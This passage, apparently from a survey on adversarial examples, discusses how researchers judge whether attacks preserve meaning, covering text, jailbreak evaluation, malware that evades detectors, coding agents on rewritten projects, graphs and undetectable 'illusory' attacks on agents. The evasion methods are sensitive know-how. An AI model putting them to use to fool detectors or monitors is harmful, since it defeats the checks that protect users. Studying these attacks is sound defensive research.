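Searching makes this problem worse. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts only 2% of texts whose meaning has changed. If a search produces 500 such texts, the checker will accept about ten, and a good model should change its answer on many of those ten.

Morris measured how easily two checkers accept texts in which he had replaced at least three words with their opposites. He scored each checker from 0 to 1, with higher scores for accepting attacks on the classifier while rejecting these reversed texts. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73 across nine combinations of model and dataset. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, scored lower every time, although it matches human ratings of translations better. This is an imperfect test of changed meaning because two opposites can nearly cancel out. In one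 review, Morris changed a statement that a film may "please those who love" a certain kind of movie to "displease those who hate" it.

### What readers made of the altered texts

Morris and colleagues evaluated two attacks that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and review dataset, and had ten online workers compare each one with its original. The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the average of 4 that the researchers required.

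*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced GeneticAttack, reported that people classified the attack's texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. The results are compatible because a text can keep its sentiment while its meaning changes. Morris and colleagues also warn that people call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words.

They then tuned the automatic checks to match human answers, requiring a similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole passages, and added a grammar checker. The table shows TextFooler's results before and after this change.

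| Reviews | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp businesses | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes films | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the earlier successes evidently depended on loose checks. But the new figures don't measure how many reviews have a valid adversarial version, because strict thresholds also reject good edits. For example, the original attack changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would probably accept, but the adjusted attack failed on that review. The word threshold caused most of the drop in success. Without it, success on Rotten Tomatoes rose to 52.9%. The workers' ratings were not a very precise standard either, since on average only about five of the ten workers chose the most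 popular of the five ratings.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger study, with 378 participants and nine word-replacement attacks on reviews of at most 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered and five original reviews, one at a time and in random order. For each review, they said whether it was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it. Later, they compared altered reviews with their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the altered version kept the original meaning. The table shows four of the attacks.

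| Texts | Labelled correctly | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. People also disagreed with the dataset's label for 11% of the originals, so the attacks added only about 17 percentage points. BAE's 55.4% is close to what guessing between two answers would give, which could mean that about half its texts had reversed their sentiment or that most had become unclear. TextFooler's texts kept their sentiment almost as often as unaltered ones did, but people thought their meaning had changed considerably, so they may be acceptable for testing a sentiment classifier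 but not a translation program.

The number of replaced words had no measurable effect on whether people gave a review its original label, but reviews with more replacements looked less natural and so raised more suspicion. Limiting the number of replacements may therefore help an attacker avoid notice, but it doesn't ensure that the review keeps its original label.

One puzzling result probably comes from miscoded answers. The paper reports that people found grammar errors more often in altered texts they took for human writing than in those they suspected. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant it had no errors. If the researchers counted "yes" as an error, correcting the mistake reverses the finding. People would then have suspected 73% of the texts they considered ungrammatical and 45% of those they considered grammatical, as one would expect.

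Other evaluations also found large gaps between automatic scores and human judgments. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes a contest entry in which only 11% of the altered texts kept their meaning, according to manual checkers. The automatic scores were much higher, partly because changing one sentence can leave most of a long text intact. In a similar evaluation, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that 7% of texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Nearly all of these texts targeted a model trained to resist attacks, which may have required more drastic changes.

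Readers don't always notice a replaced word. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people with experience of academic writing were told that a paper had been tampered with and had to find the altered paragraph, but synonym changes were still hard to detect. This doesn't contradict the result for reviews, because a whole paper has many more places to look than a 50-word review, and academic prose already contains unusual words.

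### Language models as judges

Newer studies often use a language model to judge whether an altered text has kept its meaning. *LBA* (2026), for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to assess meaning and fluency. A language model can process a whole sentence and explain its judgment, so it should detect an added "not" more reliably than a similarity threshold, but its judgments also need to be checked against human ones.

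*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compares two such judges with human labels on 529 pairs of reviews. In each pair, someone had edited the opinion of the food or the service, and the judges had to decide which opinions had stayed the same. The model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human majority in 92% of pairs, about as often as one annotator agreed with the majority of the other four. Qwen3-32B agreed in 77% to 84%, mostly because it reported changes that people had not. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the rule for accepting edits rejected half of those that were correct according to the human labels, though some of the rejected edits had faults that the labels did not cover, such as poor fluency. A judge this strict would exclude many valid adversarial examples.

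A language model judge can also score well on texts that barely differ. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service that rewords text, therefore combines the judge's verdict on 313 pairs with the number of character edits. Sentence-vector similarity added little because it correlated with the judge's verdict.

Human rewrites need checking too. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), 349 people rated how realistically original and rewritten statements followed from a short summary. The human rewrites scored lower than the originals, and the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated of 293, but none of the language models' rewrites. However, a statement can follow realistically from a summary and still add a false detail, so the ratings measure plausibility more than sameness of meaning.

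Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, give a stricter definition for questions. An altered question q′ is equivalent to q if

Entail(q ⇒ q′) = 1 and Entail(q′ ⇒ q) = 1,

where a language model decides each entailment. Entailment normally holds between statements, since a question is neither true nor false. A natural reading is that a full answer to the first question also answers the second. "Who directed the film, and when?" then entails "Who directed the film?", but not the other way round, so the two are not equivalent. Requiring both directions prevents a rewrite from quietly adding or dropping part of the question.

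### A causal defence that averages over style

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) applies the confounder theory to text. In its causal graph, X is the text, Y its label, C its content and N a set of confounders, such as style, that affect both the text and the label. The paper's example is that professional film critics use more jargon and tend to be harsher, so a model may treat jargon as a sign of a negative review. Adding jargon to a favourable review could then fool the model.

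The remedy is to average over the confounder as it occurs in all reviews, not just in reviews that look like this one:

p(y | do(x)) = ∫ p(y | x, n) p(n) dn.

Suppose professionals write 20% of all reviews but 90% of those with as much jargon as x. Suppose also that a review like x is negative in 80% of cases if a professional wrote it and in 30% if an amateur did. A classifier fitted to the data would estimate the chance of a negative review as 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75%. The adjusted figure, which uses each group's share of all reviews, is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%, so the predicted label changes to positive.

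Nobody records all the confounders behind a real review, so Zhao and colleagues replace N with random noise:

1. An encoder turns the text into a list of numbers.
2. A program makes many copies of the list and adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
3. A classifier labels the copies, and the program combines the answers.

This procedure, called smoothing, comes with a guarantee. Let p be the average probability of the leading label and q that of the runner-up. The answer can't change if the encoding moves by no more than

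R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, R is 1.28. A separate calculation gives an upper limit on how far any permitted combination of word replacements can move the encoding. If that limit is 1.0, the answer is certified for all of them. If it is 1.5, there is no certificate, though the answer may still be stable.

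The method certified correct answers for 90.6% of Yelp reviews and 76.5% of IMDB reviews, compared with 83.8% and 69.2% for the best earlier method on each. Under an actual word-replacement attack on IMDB, its accuracy was 78.3%, while the accuracy of an unprotected BERT, a widely used language model at the time, fell to 5.7%. The method also had the highest accuracy, between 74% and 83%, when the attacks added kinds of rewording absent from its training.

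The certificate covers only replacements listed in a fixed table, which researchers built from word-vector similarity. It allows any number of words to change and assumes that every resulting text keeps its label. If the table offered "passable" for "satisfying" and a similarly weak substitute for every other word of praise, a glowing review could become lukewarm and the certificate would still guarantee the original prediction, which is the same fault the certified digit classifier had.

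The causal account is also less well supported than the guarantee. Random noise shifts the encoding in every direction, including directions that carry content, and nothing in the training ties the noise to jargon or any other feature of style. The theorem depends only on how far the encoding can move, so it would hold even if the causal graph were wrong. The good results are evidence that smoothing works, but not that the method has removed the effect of style.

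### When style carries the opinion

Treating style as a nuisance assumes that it can change without changing the opinion. That assumption often holds for jargon but fails for sarcasm. "Another great sequel" praises a film, while "Great, another sequel" usually complains about one. The phrases differ only in word order and a comma. An editor who tried to correct the style of the second could reverse its sentiment.

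Whether style and content can be separated therefore depends on what the label records. Tone is mostly a nuisance for a program that sorts reviews by film genre, but it is evidence for one that detects sentiment and the label itself for one that detects sarcasm. The causal graph has an arrow from style (N) to the label (Y), so style can be informative, but averaging over style discards that information even when a reader needs it.

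As with the ages in the face photographs, removing the sarcasm can change the correct answer only if the label records readers' impression rather than the reviewer's rating. Readers supplying these labels would need to see each altered review in enough context to recognise sarcasm, because a short extract may not reveal whether "great" is sincere.

### Prompts without a reference answer

A sentiment classifier chooses between a few labels, but a language model asked to write a film review has many acceptable replies and may produce two different ones from the same prompt. If someone replaces "film" with "movie" in the request and the reply changes, that alone isn't an error.

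A set A(q) of acceptable replies to a prompt q could replace the single correct label. An error is then a reply outside A(q), and if q′ means the same as q, then A(q′) = A(q). But nobody can list this set for most prompts, so researchers test something narrower.

Some studies use only questions with short answers. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), two people tried to answer each question from the altered passage, and a third settled disagreements. Researchers then know that the passage still supports the expected answer before they count a model's failure to give it as an error. This tests meaning more directly than asking whether two passages are similar, but it doesn't work for tasks with no single expected answer, such as writing a poem.

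Sharma and colleagues give a model a question and a passage, and count its reply as faulty if the passage doesn't support it. They then change the wording of the question and keep the passage fixed. Since replies vary from run to run, their definition averages the fault over many replies. If a model made unsupported claims in 5% of replies to the original question and 40% of replies to an equivalent one, the wording would clearly matter, but one bad reply to each would show little. A reply that faithfully repeats a false passage would still meet this standard. In their tests, language models also judge whether the questions are equivalent and whether the replies are faulty, so an error in either judgment can look like a failure of the model under test.

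A third approach defines outputs that a model should never produce, such as working instructions for a weapon. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that image researchers limited the size of changes because a large change could also change the correct answer, and replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. When the forbidden output is the same for every prompt, there is no comparable reason to stay close to an original prompt and no natural limit on what the attacker may write.

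Evaluators must then judge the reply instead of the prompt, which is no easier. Rando and colleagues note that many automatic judges count any reply other than a refusal as harmful, even if it is harmless. Human judges need expertise, because most people can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Even a clearly harmful reply may not reveal a weakness in the model, for instance if the user supplied the harmful text and asked the model to repeat it.

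Some researchers think a universal ban is easier to enforce than a correct answer for every input. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, so it is still hard to define such a ban and test whether a model obeys it. They still see value in demonstrating obvious harms without a precise definition. For research meant to explain why models fail, they recommend smaller problems with formal definitions, where two groups can test the same claim and agree on whether an attack succeeded.

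## Programs, graphs and agents' observations: data that no person inspects

Few people could correctly label a compiled app, a network of a thousand linked accounts or a robot's stream of sensor readings by looking at it, though most can tell whether a review is favourable. Researchers who work with such data therefore replace the human judge with a test or a calculation. For software, they test whether the altered program still does the same thing. For graphs, they use a probability model to work out which label is most likely after the change. For agents that act over time, they check whether the altered observations still fit the way the environment normally behaves.

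### Programs that must still do the same thing

A malware detector often works from a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests, and not from the program itself. An attacker may find a change to that list that fools the detector but matches no working program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore define attacks on the program itself, which belongs to what they call the problem space. Let z be the original program and T(z) the result of a sequence of changes T. In formal terms, the four conditions that *DroidBreaker* later drew on are:

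```
available     T uses only changes that the attacker can make
equivalent    τ(z) = τ(T(z)) for every test τ in a chosen set
plausible     π(T(z)) = 1 for every check π, usually by a person
robust        A(T(z)) = T(z) for every expected clean-up step A
```

The second condition takes the place of the human label. If a harmful program does the same harm after the change, it is still malware, and a detector that accepts it is wrong. The fourth condition is stricter than necessary, because an attack would violate it if a clean-up step deleted one irrelevant line, even if the attack still worked.

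Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence through tests because no program can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. Such a checker could also be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, which is provably impossible. But we can often prove that a particular kind of change preserves a program's behavior. For example, consistently renaming a local variable normally doesn't change what the program does.

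Renaming a variable can make a large difference to a model's prediction. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) used a network to suggest a name for a short Java function that sorts a list. The network predicted "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. After they renamed the variable "array" to "ttypes", it predicted "contains" with a probability of 99.97%, although the function still sorted the list. Across three network designs of that time, their attacks produced the wrong prediction they had chosen in up to 89% of cases.

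Pierazzi and colleagues tested their definition on Android malware by adding code from ordinary apps and arranging for it never to run, so the malware's original behaviour should have stayed the same. Every altered app that their software could process without an error evaded both a standard detector and a hardened one. Evading the hardened detector required changing more features, but general statistics of the altered apps were much the same for both detectors. Counting changed features therefore made the hardened detector look safer than it was.

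Their evidence that the malware still worked comes mainly from how they built it. They also ran what they call a smoke test, installing and starting each altered app on a simulated phone. They could not check every path through the program, so some of the altered apps may no longer have been malware.

### What a test of function can miss

A set of tests covers only the inputs that someone thought of. Suppose a rule swaps the two sides of every addition, on the ground that a + b equals b + a:

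```
original                  after the rule
def join(a, b):           def join(a, b):
    return a + b              return b + a
```

Both versions add 2 and 3 to get 5. But in Python the plus sign also joins pieces of text, so the original turns "New " and "York" into "New York", while the altered version produces "YorkNew ". If all the tests use numbers, the two programs count as equivalent.

Such errors are common enough to matter. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reports that only 16 of 39 published transformations meant to preserve a program's behaviour could be reused. Some of the rest had errors in unusual cases, and others suited a different programming language or purpose. The paper recommends that a shared collection of transformations include proofs of correctness.

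Function is a good substitute for a human judge only when the label describes what the program does. For other labels, even a proof of equivalence doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Adding a line that never runs doesn't change a program's behaviour, but a tool that reports unused code should now give a different answer, and so should a model that rates how readable code is.

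The substitute works very well for predicting a program's output. The two versions of the program need to agree only on the input stated in the question, and researchers can check this by running both. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) reports that even the best proprietary models of the time were substantially unstable on this task. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found that most models handled such changes well, although a few frontier models unexpectedly did not. Because these were separate studies, the better result is weak evidence that models have improved.

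### Coding agents on rewritten software

Language models now fix bugs in whole software projects by reading files and running commands. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these coding agents still succeed after someone rewrites the project without changing what it does. Under the paper's definition, two programs are equivalent if, for every input, they have the same visible effects and either both never stop or both stop with the same return value or error.

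They used 14 kinds of rewriting, such as renaming variables, swapping the branches of a condition and adding code that never runs. To check that these preserved behaviour, they applied each kind everywhere it fitted in three projects and ran all 42,971 of the projects' tests. Every test gave the same result as before. They note that this doesn't prove equivalence, since the tests don't cover everything. They checked each kind separately and argued that a series of equivalent changes is itself equivalent. That is true if each change really is equivalent, but testing the kinds separately can't rule out two rewrites that interfere with each other.

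The main experiment used 54 faults, four language models and two scaffolds (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands). An agent may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next without any change to the project, so for each fault the researchers ran the agent 20 times on the original and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. With two sets of faults, there were 16 combinations of model, scaffold and fault set. The average success rate fell significantly in six of them, by at most 6.7 percentage points. Agents also used up to 22.9% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), even in some combinations where the success rate barely changed.

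These effects are small, but the researchers chose the rewrites at random, and an attacker who searched for the worst ones could do more damage. The results also depended on the scaffold. Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust models with one scaffold and the least robust with the other.

Some rewrites planted decoys, unused code containing a word from the fault report so that it turns up when an agent searches for that word. Although the rewrites preserved the code's function, too many decoys made them implausible. Agents often noticed that something was wrong and restored the original files, so the researchers limited how many files could contain decoys. Decoys leave the correct repair unchanged but make it harder to find, which would probably slow down a human programmer too. Without results from people, it is unclear how much of the drop in performance reflects a weakness specific to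 the models.

### A graph whose labels follow from a formula

Unlike a program, a graph has no behaviour to test. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as accounts joined by contacts, and a model may have to classify each account as a spammer or a genuine user. The perturbation budget is usually the number of links that the attacker may add or remove. Many nodes have only a few links, so an attacker with even a small budget can replace all of a node's links.

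Some researchers also require the attacker to preserve general properties of the graph, such as how many nodes have one link, two links and so on. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can preserve these counts and still rewire the entire graph. Replacing the links A–B and C–D with A–D and C–B leaves every node with as many links as before, and the attacker can repeat this step throughout the graph.

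Their alternative is to generate graphs from known probabilities. For each new node, the program

1. picks one of two classes with equal probability;
2. draws its features from a bell curve centred on a value for that class;
3. links it to each existing node with probability p if the classes match and q if they don't.

These numbers are enough to calculate the most probable class of a node from its features and links. The Bayes classifier is the rule that always picks this class, and no other rule makes fewer errors on average. Gosch and colleagues use it as the judge, written g.

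They set p to 0.63% and q to 0.15%, so a link is 4.2 times as likely between nodes of the same class as between nodes of different classes. If an account's features give no information about its class, and the rest of the graph contains equal numbers of spammers and genuine users, each link to a spammer multiplies the odds that the account is a spammer by about 4.2, and each link to a genuine user divides them by the same number. Suppose an account linked to three spammers and one genuine user starts adding genuine contacts.

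| Genuine contacts added | Spammers linked | Genuine users linked | Odds of "spammer" | Verdict of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 17.6 to 1 | Spammer |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4.2 to 1 | Spammer |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 to 1 | Tie |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 to 4.2 | Genuine |

A change is adversarial for a model f if f and g agree on the original graph G and only f changes its answer on the altered graph G′. The opposite error is over-robustness, in which g changes its answer and f does not:

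```
adversarial:    f(G) = g(G),   g(G′) = g(G),   f(G′) ≠ g(G)
over-robust:    f(G) = g(G),   g(G′) ≠ g(G),   f(G′) = g(G)
```

The second line is the graph version of an invariance-based adversarial example, except that the correct label comes from a formula instead of from people reading the altered digits.

### How often the usual budgets change the label

Gosch and colleagues linked each test node to as many nodes of the other class as the budget allowed and counted how often g's classification changed. They varied K, the distance between the two classes' average features, measured in standard deviations. The links matter most when K is small, since the features nearly determine the class when K is large.

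| | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best classifier, features only | 50.8% | 68.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy of the best classifier, features and links | 89.7% | 91.7% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Label changed, 1 link | 14.3% | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Label changed, 3 links | 58.5% | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Label changed, as many links as the node has | 75.7% | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
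| Label changed, two more than that | 100% | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

When K is 1, a budget of three links is enough to change the correct label of nearly half the nodes. The figures count nodes whose correct label changes under at least one permitted change. They don't measure the share of permitted changes that have this effect. Some leave the label the same, since an attacker may also add links that confirm it.

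Gosch and colleagues measure over-robustness as the share of a model's apparent robustness that lies beyond the point where the label changes. If a model keeps its answer through five changed links on average, but only the first four leave the label unchanged, its over-robustness is 1 − 4/5, or 20%. For a graph convolutional network, a common design that combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, over-robustness was 30.3% when K was 0.5 and the budget equalled the node's number of links. This result came from a deliberately weak attack, which linked nodes to members of the other class with similar features. A stronger attack gave 11.4%, because it usually fooled the network before the label changed.

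A network that ignores links is perfectly robust to changed links, but it can do little better than guess when K is 0.1. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels of other nodes along the links, reduced the graph convolutional network's over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing its accuracy.

Gosch and colleagues also prove that a model can minimise both kinds of error and still be as accurate as possible. This follows because the judge they chose is the most accurate classifier. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training will find such a model.

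For real graphs, nobody knows the probabilities, so g is unavailable. On Cora-ML, a network of research papers linked by citations, the graph convolutional network typically kept its prediction after more than ten link changes, even for papers that started with only one link. In the generated graphs, a node's label changed on average after no more changes than the node had links. The researchers therefore suspect over-robustness on Cora-ML too, but can't confirm it.

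### A spammer with genuine contacts

The meaning of a label in the generated graphs is also unclear. The program picks a node's class first and adds links afterwards, so adding links by hand doesn't change the class it picked. In the example above, a spammer who gains three genuine contacts is still a spammer. The Bayes classifier now labels the account "genuine" because it treats the added links as if they arose in the usual way. A model that still labels it "spammer" counts as over-robust, although it is right about the account's owner.

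Gosch and colleagues consider a different case, in which an attacker takes over a genuine account and tries to avoid notice. The account's contacts change because the person using it has changed. A model that still classifies the account as genuine makes a real mistake, and a less over-robust model might catch the takeover.

The two cases need different judges, as the raise and the forged payslip did for loan applications. The Bayes classifier gives the best prediction for a graph that nobody has tampered with. If someone may have chosen the links to mislead, the best prediction also depends on how likely that is and which links the attacker could have added.

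### Observations that fit the environment

An agent receives a new observation after each action, and an attacker can alter these observations without changing the world itself. Limiting the size of each alteration doesn't guarantee that the sequence is believable. Suppose a robot moves forward one metre per step, so its true positions are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attacker shifts each reading by half a metre to give 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5. Each reading is plausible on its own, but the robot appears to stand still, jump two metres and stand still again.

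Small statistical changes add up in the same way. If a sensor normally reads "left" half the time and an attack raises this to 55%, no single reading reveals the attack. But over 1,000 independent readings, the expected number of "left" readings rises from 500 to 550, while chance typically shifts the count by only about 16.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, therefore set the limit on the whole history h of observations and actions. Let P(h) be the probability of a history without an attack and Q(h) its probability under attack. An attack is ε-illusory if it does as much harm as possible while keeping

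KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) × ln[P(h) / Q(h)] ≤ ε.

The sum, taken over all possible histories, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The attack is then "perfect", and someone who sees only the observations and actions can do no better than guess whether it is happening.

A version of the paper's simplest example shows what the attacker gives up in such an attack. A machine sorts parcels by colour. One third of the parcels are red and two thirds are blue, and an attacker controls the camera.

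| | Attack that always lies | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|
| Camera shows a red parcel as | Blue | Blue |
| Camera shows a blue parcel as | Red | Red half the time |
| Share of parcels that appear red | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Share that the machine sorts correctly | 0 | 1/3 |

The first attack ruins every decision but doubles the share of red parcels, which anyone keeping count would notice. The second keeps the usual proportions, and the machine still gets two thirds of the parcels wrong. (The paper reports an average reward of 1/6 for its version, presumably because its rewards differ between the two states.)

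For longer tasks, the attacker must also keep the false observations consistent with the agent's actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues do this in simulated tasks such as balancing a pendulum. They show the agent a mirror image of the true starting position, which occurs just as often as the true one, then calculate how the false pendulum would respond to each push. The agent sees a pendulum that obeys the laws of physics, but chooses pushes that are wrong for the real one.

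### Whether detectors and people notice

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared these attacks with SA-MDP, an earlier attack that limits only the size of the change at each step. An automatic detector checked the observations and was tuned to raise a false alarm in about 3% of ordinary runs. The table shows results for two of the four tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a one-legged figure hop forward. Higher rewards mean the agent did better.

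| | Reward, pole | Runs flagged, pole | Reward, hopper | Runs flagged, hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 500.0 | 3.2% | 958.1 | 2.8% |
| SA-MDP | 9.3 | 100% | −761.5 | 95.6% |
| ε-illusory | 11.0 | 3.7% | −260.9 | 1.6% |
| Perfect illusory | 30.1 | 3.1% | 679.2 | 3.1% |

The ε-illusory attack did nearly as much damage as SA-MDP on the pole task, and the detector hardly ever flagged it. On the hopper, the perfect attack reduced the agent's reward by less than a third, even though it had no size limit, unlike the other two attacks.

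The low detection rates for the ε-illusory attacks are evidence about one detector and do not guarantee that the attacks are undetectable. In these tasks, the researchers replaced the exact divergence with a simpler penalty, the squared gap between each false observation and the one predicted from the previous step. Where movement is deterministic, someone who knew the physics exactly could spot even a tiny gap. On a third task, the detector flagged 3.1% of ordinary runs and none of the attacked ones. Over 1,000 attacked runs, the absence of the expected 31 or so false alarms would itself suggest that something had changed.

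The researchers also showed short videos to ten university students who did not know the study's purpose. After watching an ordinary video of each system, the students judged whether the system in each new clip was the same. They called 34% of the unaltered clips different, compared with 81% of the SA-MDP clips and 32% of the ε-illusory ones. The clips lasted 100 frames for the pendulum and ten for the pole.

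Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that people could not distinguish the illusory attacks from ordinary behaviour. The study shows that these attacks were harder to spot than SA-MDP, but it is too small to show that people can't spot them at all. Each student saw 12 unaltered and 12 illusory clips, so there were 120 judgments of each kind. Even if the judgments were independent, the results would be compatible with a true difference of about ten percentage points. The students' many false alarms suggest that they found the task hard, and longer clips would have given them more chances to notice an inconsistency.

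### The right action for a false observation

Statistical consistency does not show whether an alteration preserves the label. When the camera shows a red parcel as blue, a person looking at the same screen would also sort it as blue. The machine sorts the actual parcel wrongly, but its response matches the image, so it has made no error under a definition that asks a human judge to label the altered input.

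The best action also depends on whether an attack is under way. Under the perfect attack, every parcel that appears red is really blue, and those that appear blue are equally likely to be either colour. Treating every parcel as blue would then be right two thirds of the time, twice as often as trusting the camera. Without an attack, the same policy would missort every red parcel. The machine can't select the better policy from its observations alone, because their distribution is the same with or without the attack.

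Information from outside the camera can reveal a perfect illusion. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't receive a separate, trustworthy reward while it works, so it can't learn from its mistakes. But a sorting centre might get complaints about misrouted parcels, or add a second sensor that the attacker doesn't control. The researchers recommend better protection for the hardware that carries observations, since software that examines only those observations can't detect such an illusion.
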